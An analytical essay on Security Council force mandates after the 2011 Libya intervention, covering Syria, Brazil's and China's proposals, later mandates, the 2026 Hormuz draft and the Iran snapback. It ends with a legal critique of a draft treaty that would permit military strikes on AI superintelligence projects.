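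The lost referral had a more definite effect. Syria, like Libya, had never joined the Court, so without a referral the Court had no jurisdiction over most crimes committed there. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, created a body to collect evidence, and courts in Germany and elsewhere have since convicted a few Syrian officials. It is uncertain how many more officials the Court would have tried, since its warrant for Gaddafi never led to a trial and Assad's government would not have handed anyone over.

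Western ambassadors tended to present the death toll as a result of the vetoes. In July 2012 Araud spoke of a "ghastly list" of Syrian deaths after each veto and put the total since the uprising began at more than 17,000. The UN's human rights office later estimated that the war had killed over 306,000 civilians in its first ten years. Most of these deaths came after the vetoes, but that does not show that the vetoes caused them. Assad's forces did a large share of the killing, and Iran, Russia, armed opposition groups, their foreign backers and the Islamic State group helped to prolong the war.

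The Libyan campaign contributed to any of those deaths only if it turned a Russian abstention into a veto and the blocked resolution would have changed what the fighters in Syria did. The first condition is plausible for October 2011 but much less so afterwards. There is little evidence for the second. A resolution probably had its best chance of changing the fighting in February 2012, when estimates of the dead were still around 6,000 and thirteen Council members and the Arab League supported the same plan. Two months later, Russia and China joined the rest of the Council in backing Annan's proposals, but Assad's army kept shelling Syrian towns.

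## Force mandates after Libya: proposals and practice

On 9 November 2011, Brazil proposed rules for future military interventions to protect civilians. This was nine days after NATO ended its operation in Libya and five weeks after the first veto on Syria. Brazil's ambassador, Maria Luiza Ribeiro Viotti, who had warned in March that force might do more harm than good, presented the rules to the Security Council. The concept note "Responsibility while protecting" set them out and was attached to the *Letter dated 9 November 2011 from the Permanent Representative of Brazil* (2011).

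### Brazil's rules for protectors

The phrase came from President Dilma Rousseff, who had complained to the UN General Assembly in September that "we hear little about responsibility in protecting". According to *Brazil as a Norm Entrepreneur* (2013), a working paper from a Berlin research institute, young diplomats in the foreign ministry then drafted the note quickly. The Igarapé Institute's *Implementing the Responsibility to Protect* (2013), a Brazilian conference report, describes the note as a response to the perception that Resolution 1973 was disproportionate and to allegations that NATO had used excessive force.

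Brazil did not reject R2P, and it accepted that the Council could authorize force to protect people. It wanted conditions on that power:

- States had to exhaust all peaceful means first.
- Each authorization had to have legal, operational and time limits.
- The force had to be proportionate, cause as little violence and instability as possible, and never do more harm than it was meant to prevent.
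- The Council needed better procedures to monitor how states interpreted and carried out its resolutions, and had to hold them accountable.

The most disputed part of Brazil's note was its requirement that the three "pillars" of R2P follow one another in strict chronological order. UN officials define these pillars as follows: a state's duty to protect its own people, other states' duty to help it do so, and collective action when it manifestly fails. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Conversation on the Responsibility While Protecting in Brazil* (2012) lists this sequence as one of the proposal's three main issues, along with monitoring and the exhaustion of peaceful means.

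Western governments objected that a fixed order would waste time when people were about to die, as in Benghazi, which Gaddafi's tanks reached two days after the Council voted. The Igarapé Institute notes that Brazilian officials took "last resort" to mean exhausting all available means before any coercion. This was also stricter than Article 42 of the Charter, which does not require the Council to try other measures first. Brazil soon gave way on this point. At a debate at UN headquarters on 21 February, announced by the Brazilian government (2012), its foreign minister, Antonio Patriota, defended the proposal but presented the sequence as a matter of logic and political prudence, no longer as a timetable.

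The rule about harm had a different weakness, which is that nobody can know in advance how many people a war will kill. Analysts may not agree afterwards either, as the argument over Kuperman's estimates shows. The rule is sensible as a guide to planning, but as a legal test, people could use it to condemn almost any intervention or none.

Monitoring was the most useful demand, because the Council had received no regular assessment of whether NATO's strikes were necessary to protect civilians. But Brazil did not say who would do the monitoring or what would happen after a bad report. It also assumed that an authorization would run until the Council suspended it with a new resolution, which left the reverse veto in place. The time limits Brazil demanded would have dealt with that problem, but diplomats argued far more about sequence.

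The proposal faded for ordinary reasons. Brazil's term on the Council ended seven weeks after Viotti presented the note, so its diplomats could no longer press for the rules in negotiations over new mandates. Patriota left the foreign ministry in August 2013, and Rousseff did little to promote the idea. Western diplomats tended to hear it as an attack on NATO, while Russia and China could complain about Libya without committing themselves to a procedure. In *Brazil and the Responsibility to Protect*, Kenkel (2015) still considers the note an important advance in the debate.

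In a 2014 UN debate, Brazil was still asking for "full regard" for its idea. It also objected to treating force used with a state's consent as a form of prevention, because that would make force without consent seem the only real response to atrocities. The objection was a fine doctrinal point, but by then consent had become the main dividing line in the Council's practice.

### A Chinese version

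In mid-2012 Ruan Zongze proposed "responsible protection". He was vice president of the China Institute of International Studies, the Chinese foreign ministry's think tank. According to Sustainable Security's *China and the Responsibility to Protect* (2016), the government has never formally adopted the concept as its policy on R2P.

Like Brazil, Ruan wanted states to exhaust diplomacy before using force and to be monitored when they used it. He thought only the Security Council could authorize force. He also added three requirements that went further than Brazil's: outsiders must protect innocent people rather than a particular party or armed group, they must not use protection to overthrow a government, and those who intervene must help rebuild the country afterwards.

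Each of these rules addresses something that happened in Libya. Under the first, NATO could hardly have bombed the defenders of Sirte while the NTC shelled the city. The ban on overthrowing a government would have added a limit that Resolution 1973 lacked. The duty to rebuild would have made the intervening governments plan for the militias and weapons they left behind.

Gegout and Suzuki (2020) see "responsible protection" as a sign that China is becoming a maker of norms, not just a taker. That puts a lot of weight on an idea the government left to a scholar. China never put Ruan's rules into a draft resolution, which would have made the Western powers vote on them. The United States, Britain and France would probably have found them unacceptable anyway, since a government that knows it cannot lose power has less reason to stop killing.

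### The mandates that followed

The Security Council continued to authorize force after Libya, so Terry's 2015 argument that it had "reverted to its former paralysis" because Russia and China would no longer give NATO states a mandate for action is too broad. The following table compares Resolution 1973 with seven later authorizations.

| Case | Vote | Host consent | Purpose | Initial term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
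| Libya, March 2011 (Resolution 1973) | 10–0, 5 abstaining | None | Protect civilians, enforce a no-fly zone | No end date |
| Mali, December 2012 (2085) | Unanimous | Requested | Help the army retake the north from armed groups | One year |
| DR Congo, March 2013 (2098) | Unanimous | Yes | "Neutralize" armed groups in the east | To 31 March 2014 |
| Central African Republic, December 2013 (2127) | Unanimous | Requested | Protect civilians, restore order | One year |
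| South Sudan, August 2016 (2304) | 11–0, 4 abstaining | Government objected, later agreed | Protect civilians, UN sites and the capital's airport | To 15 December 2016 |
| Haiti, October 2023 (2699) | 13–0, 2 abstaining | Requested | Help the police fight gangs | One year |
| Haiti, September 2025 (2793) | 12–0, 3 abstaining | Yes | Replace the first mission with a larger force against gangs | One year |
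| Gaza, November 2025 (2803) | 13–0, 2 abstaining | Israel and the Palestinian Authority agreed, Hamas did not | Security, demilitarization, protection of civilians | To 31 December 2027 |

Russia and China voted for all three mandates of 2012 and 2013, when their anger about Libya was fresh and they were vetoing draft resolutions on Syria. The Congolese mandate was particularly aggressive. The Council created an intervention brigade of about 3,000 troops inside an existing peacekeeping mission and told it to attack armed groups without waiting to be attacked, though members added that this set no precedent.

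France, a NATO state, also received mandates in this period. In April 2013 the Council authorized French troops to use force in support of the UN mission in Mali, and in December it let them fight alongside African troops in the Central African Republic. Both votes were unanimous and took place before Terry published his article.

Russia and China also accepted a European naval operation off Libya itself. In October 2015 the Council allowed states, for one year, to inspect and seize migrant smugglers' boats on the high seas there, with only Venezuela abstaining. European governments had hoped to pursue the smugglers into Libyan waters and onto the coast, but they obtained neither Libyan consent nor a resolution for that.

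Later votes were less united. Russia and China abstained on Haiti in 2023, although its government had asked for help against gangs that controlled much of the capital, and they abstained again in 2025, this time with Pakistan. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued in 2023 that sending armed forces to another country was an extreme measure even when that country asked for it. Libya may have contributed to that caution, but so may Haiti's long experience of foreign interventions, the weak legitimacy of its unelected government, and Russia's and China's relations with Washington, which were far worse than in 2013.

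Every later mandate in the table also had an end date. The Council normally set end dates for peacekeeping missions before 2011 too, so these dates do not show that Libya changed its practice. Resolution 1973 had no end date, which was typical of a rarer kind of mandate that authorized a coalition to fight a government.

Consent also partly serves as an end date, because the host government can withdraw it. In June 2023 Mali's military rulers told the UN mission to leave, and two weeks later the Council voted unanimously to close it. No permanent member could realistically have kept the troops there by vetoing that resolution, because the mission could not operate in a hostile country. Gaddafi had no such power over NATO. The drawback is that a government can use the same power to expel foreigners who are protecting people from its own army.

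Supporters of R2P sometimes point to how often the Council still mentions it. By their count, four resolutions had referred to the principle before 2011, and more than eighty had by the early 2020s. This shows that the Council could still use the language after Libya. But many of those references only recall a government's primary responsibility to protect its own people, often in a resolution on a peacekeeping mission the government has accepted. An increase in such references is poor evidence that members are more willing to use force against a government that fails in that responsibility.

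### Force against a government that refuses it

Since Libya, the Council has not authorized states to wage a military campaign against a functioning government, though it has come close in a few cases.

One was South Sudan in July 2016, when troops loyal to President Salva Kiir fought those of his rival Riek Machar in the capital, Juba. The Council decided to add a protection force of up to 4,000 troops to the UN mission. They could engage "any actor" preparing to attack civilians or UN sites, including Kiir's army. South Sudan's delegate protested that his government had not consented, and Russia and China gave that as a reason for abstaining. Kiir's government accepted the force under the threat of an arms embargo, but was able to delay it for months because the UN needed its cooperation to deploy.

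In January 2017 President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia refused to leave office after losing an election, and West African governments prepared to remove him by force. The Security Council unanimously supported their efforts "by political means first" but did not authorize force. West African troops entered the country at the invitation of the election's winner, Adama Barrow, whom most governments already recognized as president. Jammeh left within days. Russia and China did not object to this change of ruler under military pressure, because the recognized president had asked for the intervention.

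Gaza is harder to classify. The Council authorized an international stabilization force whose tasks, according to the American ambassador Mike Waltz, include dismantling "terrorist infrastructure" and decommissioning weapons. Hamas, which governed the territory until the war and still held part of it when the Council voted, said the resolution did not meet Palestinians' demands, according to TRT World's *UN Security Council passes US draft resolution on Gaza peace plan*. The force could therefore fight a governing authority that had not agreed to its terms. But no state recognizes Hamas as the government of a country, and the Palestinian Authority, which many states do recognize, supported the draft.

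The Gaza vote resembles the one on Libya. Russia had circulated a counter-draft and complained that the American text left too much undefined. Waltz answered that "colleagues' hesitation here is the true enemy". Russia and China abstained, and Russia cited the wishes of the Palestinian Authority and Arab governments, much as China had cited the Arab League in 2011. So both countries are still willing to let an unclear mandate pass when governments in the region support it, though the Gaza mandate, unlike the Libya mandate, expires.

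The Council has stopped authorizing force to protect people against the wishes of a functioning state, but it had hardly ever done so. Resolution 1973, which passed with five abstentions, was the first time, as the political scientists Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams pointed out in 2011. The Council had backed force against North Korea in 1950 and Iraq in 1990, but both had invaded a neighbour. The 1994 mandate for Haiti came at the request of the country's elected president. "Collapse" is therefore a strong word for the loss of a practice with one example.

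The loss may still be serious. Governments commit some of the worst atrocities against their own people, and a rule that depends on consent does not protect the victims, because those governments are the least likely to invite foreign troops.

### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

In April 2026 the Council came within days of voting on whether to authorise force against a government's wishes. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran retaliated against Israel and against Gulf states that host American bases, and attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. In March the Council condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours in Resolution 2817, by thirteen votes to none. Russia and China abstained, although nearly 140 states had co-sponsored the text, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2817 (2026)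 Condemning Iran's 'Egregious Attacks' against Neighbours* (2026).

Bahrain then circulated a draft on shipping. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) traces how the draft was cut down over the next two weeks. The first version, under Chapter VII, would have authorized states to use "all necessary means" in and around the strait to secure passage and stop attempts to close it. The authorization would have lasted until the Council decided otherwise, so the United States, already at war with Iran, could have vetoed any attempt to end it (a "reverse veto").

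Several members besides Russia and China objected, and wanted a clearer purpose, a smaller area and an end date. France, which had pressed hardest for Resolution 1973, wanted to limit any force strictly to defence. Bahrain removed the reference to Chapter VII from the draft, narrowed the area to the strait and adjacent waters, and added a term of at least six months. An intermediate version reported by Interfax (2026) still expressly covered the territorial waters of Iran and Oman. Bahrain then accepted the French wording, "all defensive means necessary", and finally dropped the authorization.

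The draft resolution put to a vote on 7 April only "strongly encouraged" states to coordinate defensive efforts such as escorting merchant ships. Eleven members voted for it, Colombia and Pakistan abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. Agence France-Presse's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that the sponsors had already removed the permission to use force that the Gulf states wanted.

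In his *Explanation of vote by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia after the UNSC Vote*, Nebenzia reminded members that Resolution 1973 on Libya had been "distorted" and loosely interpreted. Trust in states that promoted force behind "noble pretexts and vague language", he said, "was exhausted back then". He warned that governments acting in bad faith could read even the final draft as permission to use force, and pointed out that the sponsors had told participating states to obey the laws of war.

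This was a fair reading of the first draft, but it was much less convincing by 7 April, when the sponsors had removed both the authorization and the reference to Chapter VII. Nebenzia also weakened his case by saying that states could already protect their ships in self-defence without a resolution. If so, encouraging them to do it would have added little.

Libya took up two sentences of Nebenzia's long speech. He spent more time on Iran's rights in its own waters, the danger to negotiations, and the American and Israeli strikes, which the draft did not mention. He also said that Russia and China had seen "no room for amending the text" from the start. Russia was Iran's partner and opposed the American war, so it would probably have vetoed the draft even without the Libyan precedent. The French objections may be better evidence of what Council members had learned, because France was not shielding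 Iran and still refused to support an open-ended permission to use force.

On 7 May, Bahrain and the United States presented another draft resolution, which called on Iran to stop its attacks in the Strait of Hormuz (UN DPPA's *Bahrain and US float Security Council resolution Strait of Hormuz* (2026)).

### Sanctions that no veto could stop

The Council's most ambitious attempt to settle a future decision in advance also concerned Iran. Under a clause in Resolution 2231 that diplomats called the "snapback", any state taking part in the nuclear agreement could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another. The UN sanctions in six earlier resolutions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within thirty days to keep them lifted. If no member proposed such a resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to.

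Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop sanctions on Iran from returning, because the vote was on whether to keep the sanctions relief. They knowingly accepted this when they voted for Resolution 2231. Their concession was limited, since the snapback restored sanctions under Article 41 but did not authorize force, and the option to use it would expire on 18 October 2025.

The first attempt to use the snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions on Iran failed. In August 2020 the Trump administration sent the Council a notification to start the process, although the United States had left the nuclear agreement two years earlier. Thirteen of the other fourteen members rejected its claim that it was still a participant, and the Council's president declined to proceed. The United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other government agreed. The procedure prevented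 a veto, but governments could still dispute who was entitled to start it.

Britain, France and Germany were still in the agreement when they gave notice of the snapback on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had far exceeded the agreement's limits on enriched uranium, and UN inspectors had been unable to verify its stockpile since the Israeli and American strikes in June. They offered to delay the snapback if Iran let the inspectors back in, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but Iran did not satisfy them.

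On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief. Only Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted in favour, with nine members against and two abstaining, so the draft failed without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September. The mechanism worked as intended, since Russia and China would have blocked the sanctions under the ordinary rules.

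Russia and China refused to accept the result. They argued that the three European governments had no right to trigger the snapback because they had broken the agreement themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. They also maintained that Resolution 2231 had ended on schedule. *End of the 'unipolar order'* (2026), a report in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, quotes China's ambassador, Fu Cong, repeating in September 2026 that the resolution had "expired on Oct 18, 2025".

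The argument about expiry depends on the first one, about whether the Europeans' notification was valid. Under Resolution 2231, the final termination of sanctions would not take place if the snapback had already happened, and the Europeans completed it three weeks before the deadline. The resolution required only that a participant believe there was significant non-performance, which favours the Europeans. But no court has ruled on the question, and governments that consider the notification void have acted accordingly.

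The snapback also revived a sanctions committee of Council members and a panel of experts to report on violations. Members could not agree on a chair, so the committee could not meet for substantive work, and they never approved the experts the Secretary-General proposed. On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted for the draft, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. Nebenzia said the draft had no legal basis because the snapback itself had been illegal, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

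The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said that the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation with Iran, and that vetoes like this one protected governments from reports on their own conduct. In March 2024 Russia had vetoed the renewal of the panel on North Korea, while the sanctions themselves, which had no end date, stayed in force. The two cases show a drawback of sunset clauses that people debating Libya tend to miss. An end date on a permission to use force makes the states using it ask for renewal, but if the monitors' term also has an end date, one permanent member can remove them by vetoing its renewal.

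France said it would study other ways to enforce the Iran sanctions. One option is to set up a monitoring team outside the UN, as several governments did after the North Korea panel ended. Such a team could publish evidence of violations, but Russia and China would have no duty to cooperate with it.

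## Advance authority to stop AI development by force

With the Iran snapback, governments agreed in 2015 on a penalty that some of them imposed ten years later. Some AI researchers want governments to agree in a similar way on when they may use military force against a project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would permit such force. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that has long warned superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

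They cite attacks on Iran and Iraq as precedents for using force, but not Libya, which is a better test of their text. In 2011 the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians and let the states using force decide what that protection required.

### Why some researchers want force available

The argument starts from the claim that an ASI built with anything like current techniques would probably kill everyone, whoever built it. Experts disagree about this. Many put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, according to Scher and colleagues, who argue that even this risk would justify halting development, for decades if necessary.

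A halt to AI development would have to cover every country. If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together, developers in another country might catch up in a couple of years. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has survived India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquiring the bomb, but Scher and colleagues think a treaty on artificial superintelligence could not survive even one such failure. They therefore want a way to stop a government that refuses to sign and can withstand sanctions.

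Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called in TIME magazine in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025).

Governments that doubt the danger would see such a strike as an attack on their industry. In February 2011 all fifteen Council members at least agreed to demand an end to the violence in Libya. Governments have no comparable agreement about ASI, and such a treaty would achieve little until the main ones shared its drafters' fear.

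### What Article XII permits

The draft treaty limits how much computation developers may use to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia processor, must be in a declared and monitored facility. The upper limit is deliberately low because nobody can reliably predict what an AI will be able to do before it is trained. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit.

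Under Article XII, any party to the treaty may take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is building or deploying ASI in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to. That party may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips, bomb AI hardware, or disable facilities that directly enable AI development. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

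A definition in Article II makes the trigger easier to meet by providing that unauthorized development above the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The attacking state therefore has to show the size of a training run but not its purpose. This is a clearer test than whether civilians are "under threat of attack", the wording of Resolution 1973. But it would also treat a company training an oversized translation program as trying to build ASI, and only the requirements of necessity and proportionality would protect the company from attack.

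| | Resolution 1973 | Article XII of the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Civilians or populated areas in Libya under threat of attack | Credible evidence of work towards ASI, anywhere, in breach of the treaty's limits |
| Who acts | Any UN member that has notified the Secretary-General | Any party to the treaty |
| Excluded aims | None named, though it bars any foreign occupation force | Regime change, territorial acquisition, resource extraction and broader military objectives, with permanent occupation also banned |
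| Public statement | None required | Purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, at the start or as soon as security permits |
| End conditions | None, so the permission lasts until the Council ends it | Coalition certification, verified surrender or destruction of the assets, or the acting state's own decision |
| Review | Reports by the Secretary-General, with no ruling on particular strikes | The treaty's Executive Council reviews each action |
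| Ban on reprisals | None | Parties promise not to retaliate against measured actions |

### Tighter wording without a prior vote

Several of these clauses cover subjects that the sponsors of Resolution 1973 left out. If the intervening governments had published in March 2011 their conditions for stopping, Cameron, Obama and Sarkozy would have had to contradict them openly when they tied the end of the bombing to Gaddafi's departure. If the resolution had included a sentence on regime change, South Africa could have cited it when it complained. The safeguard is limited, though, because paragraph 6 requires a statement for each action but does not prevent a state from issuing a second one with harder conditions.

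The draft restricts ground troops less than the Libyan mandate did. The Security Council excluded an occupation force "of any form", whereas Article XII of the draft prohibits only permanent occupation. An army could hold a foreign city for a year while it searched for chips and still claim to comply.

The largest difference is in who must agree before the first strike. In 2011 ten members of the Council voted that the situation in Libya called for force, and the intervening states then chose the targets. Under Article XII, a single state may decide without any other government's agreement whether the evidence is credible, whether other measures would be too slow, and which buildings to destroy.

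In February 2003 the American secretary of state showed the Security Council intelligence about Iraqi weapons programmes, much of which turned out to be false. Other governments could question the evidence before the war, and many refused to support it, though the United States invaded anyway. Under the draft treaty, other governments might see the evidence only after an attack.

### Could the United States or China block a finding against itself?

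An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the treaty. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions, so a proposal fails if the members disagree. The article does not require a member to step aside when the Council is judging that member's conduct. If China bombed a data centre and the United States considered the attack disproportionate, the Council could say so only with China's agreement.

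The draft provides no voting rule other than consensus. A lawyer might argue that this rule does not cover the review of a strike, because a review is reactive, but a majority on a council of two also means both members. A finding against either country would be possible only if more states joined the Council and decided such cases by majority, or if the accused country had to abstain.

The Council must also agree by consensus to inspect a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. But it couldn't veto another state's attack on that site, because Protective Actions don't need a vote. A Council member could veto an official finding that its own Protective Actions were wrong.

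The end conditions have a similar weakness. An action must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, but the draft does not specify who certifies this. Whether it is the Executive Council or the treaty's technical body, either Council member could block certification, because each can refuse to agree in the Council and can veto the technical body's decisions. A verified surrender of the chips also ends the action, but somebody has to verify that too. If the United States or China were the attacker, it could block certification and continue, which would be a new form of the reverse veto.

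Under Article III of an earlier version of the treaty, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's leaders, a conference of all the parties would have elected the Executive Council and considered questions of compliance. That would give smaller states more influence, but the United States and China would be less likely to accept it. Scher and colleagues want a small Council because it can respond quickly and reflects which countries lead in AI.

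They could limit the power to keep fighting without bringing back the conference. Elsewhere in Article III, the head of the technical body may tighten the training limits at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If the same rule applied to Protective Actions, a state could strike immediately but would need both governments' approval to continue past thirty days. But a real violator with one ally on the Council could wait out the thirty days.

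### Force against a state that never signed

The drafters want Article XII to apply to non-parties too, but under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives obligations under the Charter priority over those in other agreements, so even a hundred governments could not remove a non-party's protection from attack by signing a treaty among themselves. Most international lawyers also regard the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that any treaty conflicting with it is void.

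Scher and colleagues' Article XII "authorizes" Protective Actions, whereas the agreement in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) "acknowledges the right of states" to carry out narrow attacks, which assumes that states already have that right. Only the second wording could work against a state that has not joined the agreement, and the existing right would have to be self-defence.

Paragraph 1 of Article XII invokes self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter and adds that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. *Article XII*, the version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the same claim. But Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI is not an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. Under the classic test, from a dispute between the United States and Britain over an incident in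 1837, the need for self-defence must leave no choice of means and no time to deliberate. A training run that might contribute to a dangerous AI some years later is hard to fit into that test, especially if the people running it mean no harm.

Governments have rejected a similar argument before. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, it said it was defending itself against a future bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack.

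The drafters could reply that these rules assume a state can survive a first attack and then respond. If an ASI could kill everyone, the last chance for self-defence would come before anyone switched it on. This is a serious argument for attacking a project close to success, but a much weaker one for a first strike on a modest cluster of chips, which Article XII could also permit.

The Security Council could supply the missing authority. Its members have read "threat to the peace" broadly enough to cover a dangerous AI project, and if the United States and China both wanted action, they would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Scher and colleagues list an appeal to the Council as a first step but do not require its permission. They also mistakenly cite Chapter VII of the Charter as a precedent for Protective Actions, because Chapter VII gives the power to authorize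 force to the Council as a body, not to each state that feels threatened.

Force against a party to the treaty has a better legal basis, because a state can consent to foreign military action on its territory. African governments gave similar consent in Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty, which allows the Union to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity if its assembly decides to. Libya was a member, but the African Union did not use this power in 2011. Lawyers dispute whether such advance consent is still valid if the government objects at the time of the intervention.

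The treaty would change the politics of an attack even where it did not change the law, because its parties would promise not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions or impose sanctions over them. A non-party would have made no such promise, and if the strike on it was unlawful, it could shoot down the attacking aircraft in self-defence and ask other non-parties for help.

### From a data centre to a government

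Suppose Ruritania, a country that never signed the treaty, puts 50,000 chips as powerful as H100s into one data centre and starts a large training run. Sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council both fail, and the United States decides to act under the treaty.

In the data centre case, American aircraft destroy the building. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, the 50,000 in the building would pass the 10²⁴ limit in less than a day, which meets the trigger in paragraph 2. Paragraph 3 covers military attacks on AI hardware, and the Americans publish the statement that paragraph 6 requires. The strike is the equivalent of bombing the tanks outside Benghazi, the case the drafters plainly had in mind.

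Ruritania has moved 5,000 chips into warehouses, a university and the basement of a hospital. Just 1,600 of them, linked efficiently, could pass the limit in a week, so destroying most of the chips would not be enough to remove the legal trigger. Paragraph 3 lets the Americans seize or destroy any cluster above the sixteen-chip limit. Paragraph 4 requires them to minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". That is a weak promise, though the laws of war would still protect the hospital. Paragraph 5 would not prevent them from sending soldiers to search buildings, as long as the soldiers eventually left.

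The Americans cannot find all the chips, so they consider cutting off the electricity. Paragraph 3 arguably covers a power station built for the data centre, as a facility "directly enabling AI development", but on any normal reading it does not cover one that supplies a whole city. Paragraph 4 should also protect the city's station, because it requires proportionality and mentions essential services. But an American official could argue that cutting the power is the only way to stop chips that nobody can locate, and this argument will sound more persuasive the worse the search goes.

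Paragraph 3 probably covers a plant that makes AI chips, since the treaty restricts their manufacture and elsewhere counts the machinery among "ASI-enabling assets". An ordinary electronics factory should be safe. A factory that makes cooling systems for many industries is a harder case. The treaty's definition of AI hardware includes cooling equipment and power supplies, so the factory could become a target if the Americans read the text broadly.

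**The leaders.** Ruritania's president promises to rebuild. Paragraph 3 mentions hardware, facilities and assets, but no people. Its list only gives examples, however, so whether the Americans may remove him depends mainly on paragraph 5, which limits Protective Actions strictly to preventing ASI and forbids states to use them "as a pretext for" regime change. This most naturally means that the Americans may not set out to overthrow the president. But a pretext is a false reason, and the American government may sincerely believe that he will never give up. It could then claim that removing him was necessary to prevent ASI. Defenders of NATO made much the same argument about Gaddafi.

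The drafters could close this gap by forbidding any attack intended to kill a country's leaders or remove its government, whatever the reason. The Americans might then have to bomb Ruritania again every time it rebuilt. The drafters should decide openly whether to accept that drawback.

Suppose Ruritania now hands over 4,000 chips and claims that bombs destroyed the remaining 1,000. An attack can make such a claim harder to check, just as the strikes of June 2025 made it harder to account for Iran's uranium. If the United States is unconvinced, it can block certification. Ruritania cannot use the treaty's dispute procedure, because it is not a party. China could complain on its behalf, but the United States would have to agree to any finding.

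### Would states act anyway?

Scher and colleagues recognize that states could misuse Article XII, but they argue that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires. Similar treaties leave the threat of force unstated, but they made it explicit so that potential violators would know what to expect and so that the agreement could limit its use. They also set short deadlines, hoping that states would wait for a ruling before attacking. An accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and a country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision.

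The reply is right about governments that have already decided to act. The Security Council did not authorize Stuxnet, the computer worm that reportedly came from the United States and Israel and wrecked Iranian centrifuges, or the strikes on Iran in June 2025. If such attacks are going to happen anyway, a rule that requires a public statement and forbids conquest is better than no rule.

Libya shows that authorization can also help bring about a war. The United States had made the Council's approval a condition of acting, so the campaign might not have happened without the vote. Article XII could have the same effect on cautious governments, which might lend airfields or open their airspace because the attack would be lawful under the treaty. The drafters would welcome that if the project is dangerous, but if the evidence is wrong, the treaty will have helped cause a war that those governments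 would otherwise have stayed out of.

A treaty limit restrains a state only if breaking it would harm that state. With the Executive Council deadlocked, the harm to the United States or China would be mostly to its reputation. That may deter a minor abuse, but probably not an attack that a president believes will save humanity.

### Counting chips and consenting in advance

The drafters have one advantage over the Security Council, because inspectors can count chips, whereas nobody could say exactly when Libyan civilians were safe. Parties would have to report the location, type and quantity of the chips in their monitored clusters to the treaty's technical body, with serial numbers where available, and update the list at least every 90 days. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with more than 10,000 H100s by its size, heat and electrical equipment, but clusters of a thousand or fewer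 are easier to hide.

Knowledge is harder to control. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that pace, in a little over four years, a training run at the lower limit of 10²² FLOP could produce an AI as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ today. This is why the treaty also bans some research. But the top AI companies employ several thousand researchers, by the drafters' estimate, and they would still have their knowledge after a data centre was bombed.

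A state that wanted to keep attacking could therefore nearly always find a reason. Under paragraph 7, the conditions for stopping may include safeguards against forbidden research, and an attacker could insist that the threat remains as long as researchers are free to start again. In June 2025 Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in the same campaign that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for narrow strikes on facilities.

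The treaty would also differ from the Libyan mandate because its parties would consent before any case arose, a choice Gaddafi's government did not have. A government that does not know whether it will one day be the attacker or the target has a reason to want fair rules. But consent would be unequal, because Article XIV would let the two members of the Executive Council, the United States and China, amend the treaty for all parties without the others' agreement. They could, for example, delete the words "regime change" from Article XII.

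A party that objected could withdraw on twelve months' notice. It would first have to send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or disable them, and would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. Finke suggests four months' notice, based partly on how fast companies can build data centres. Short notice would reassure a party that feared being trapped, but would give the others less time to react.

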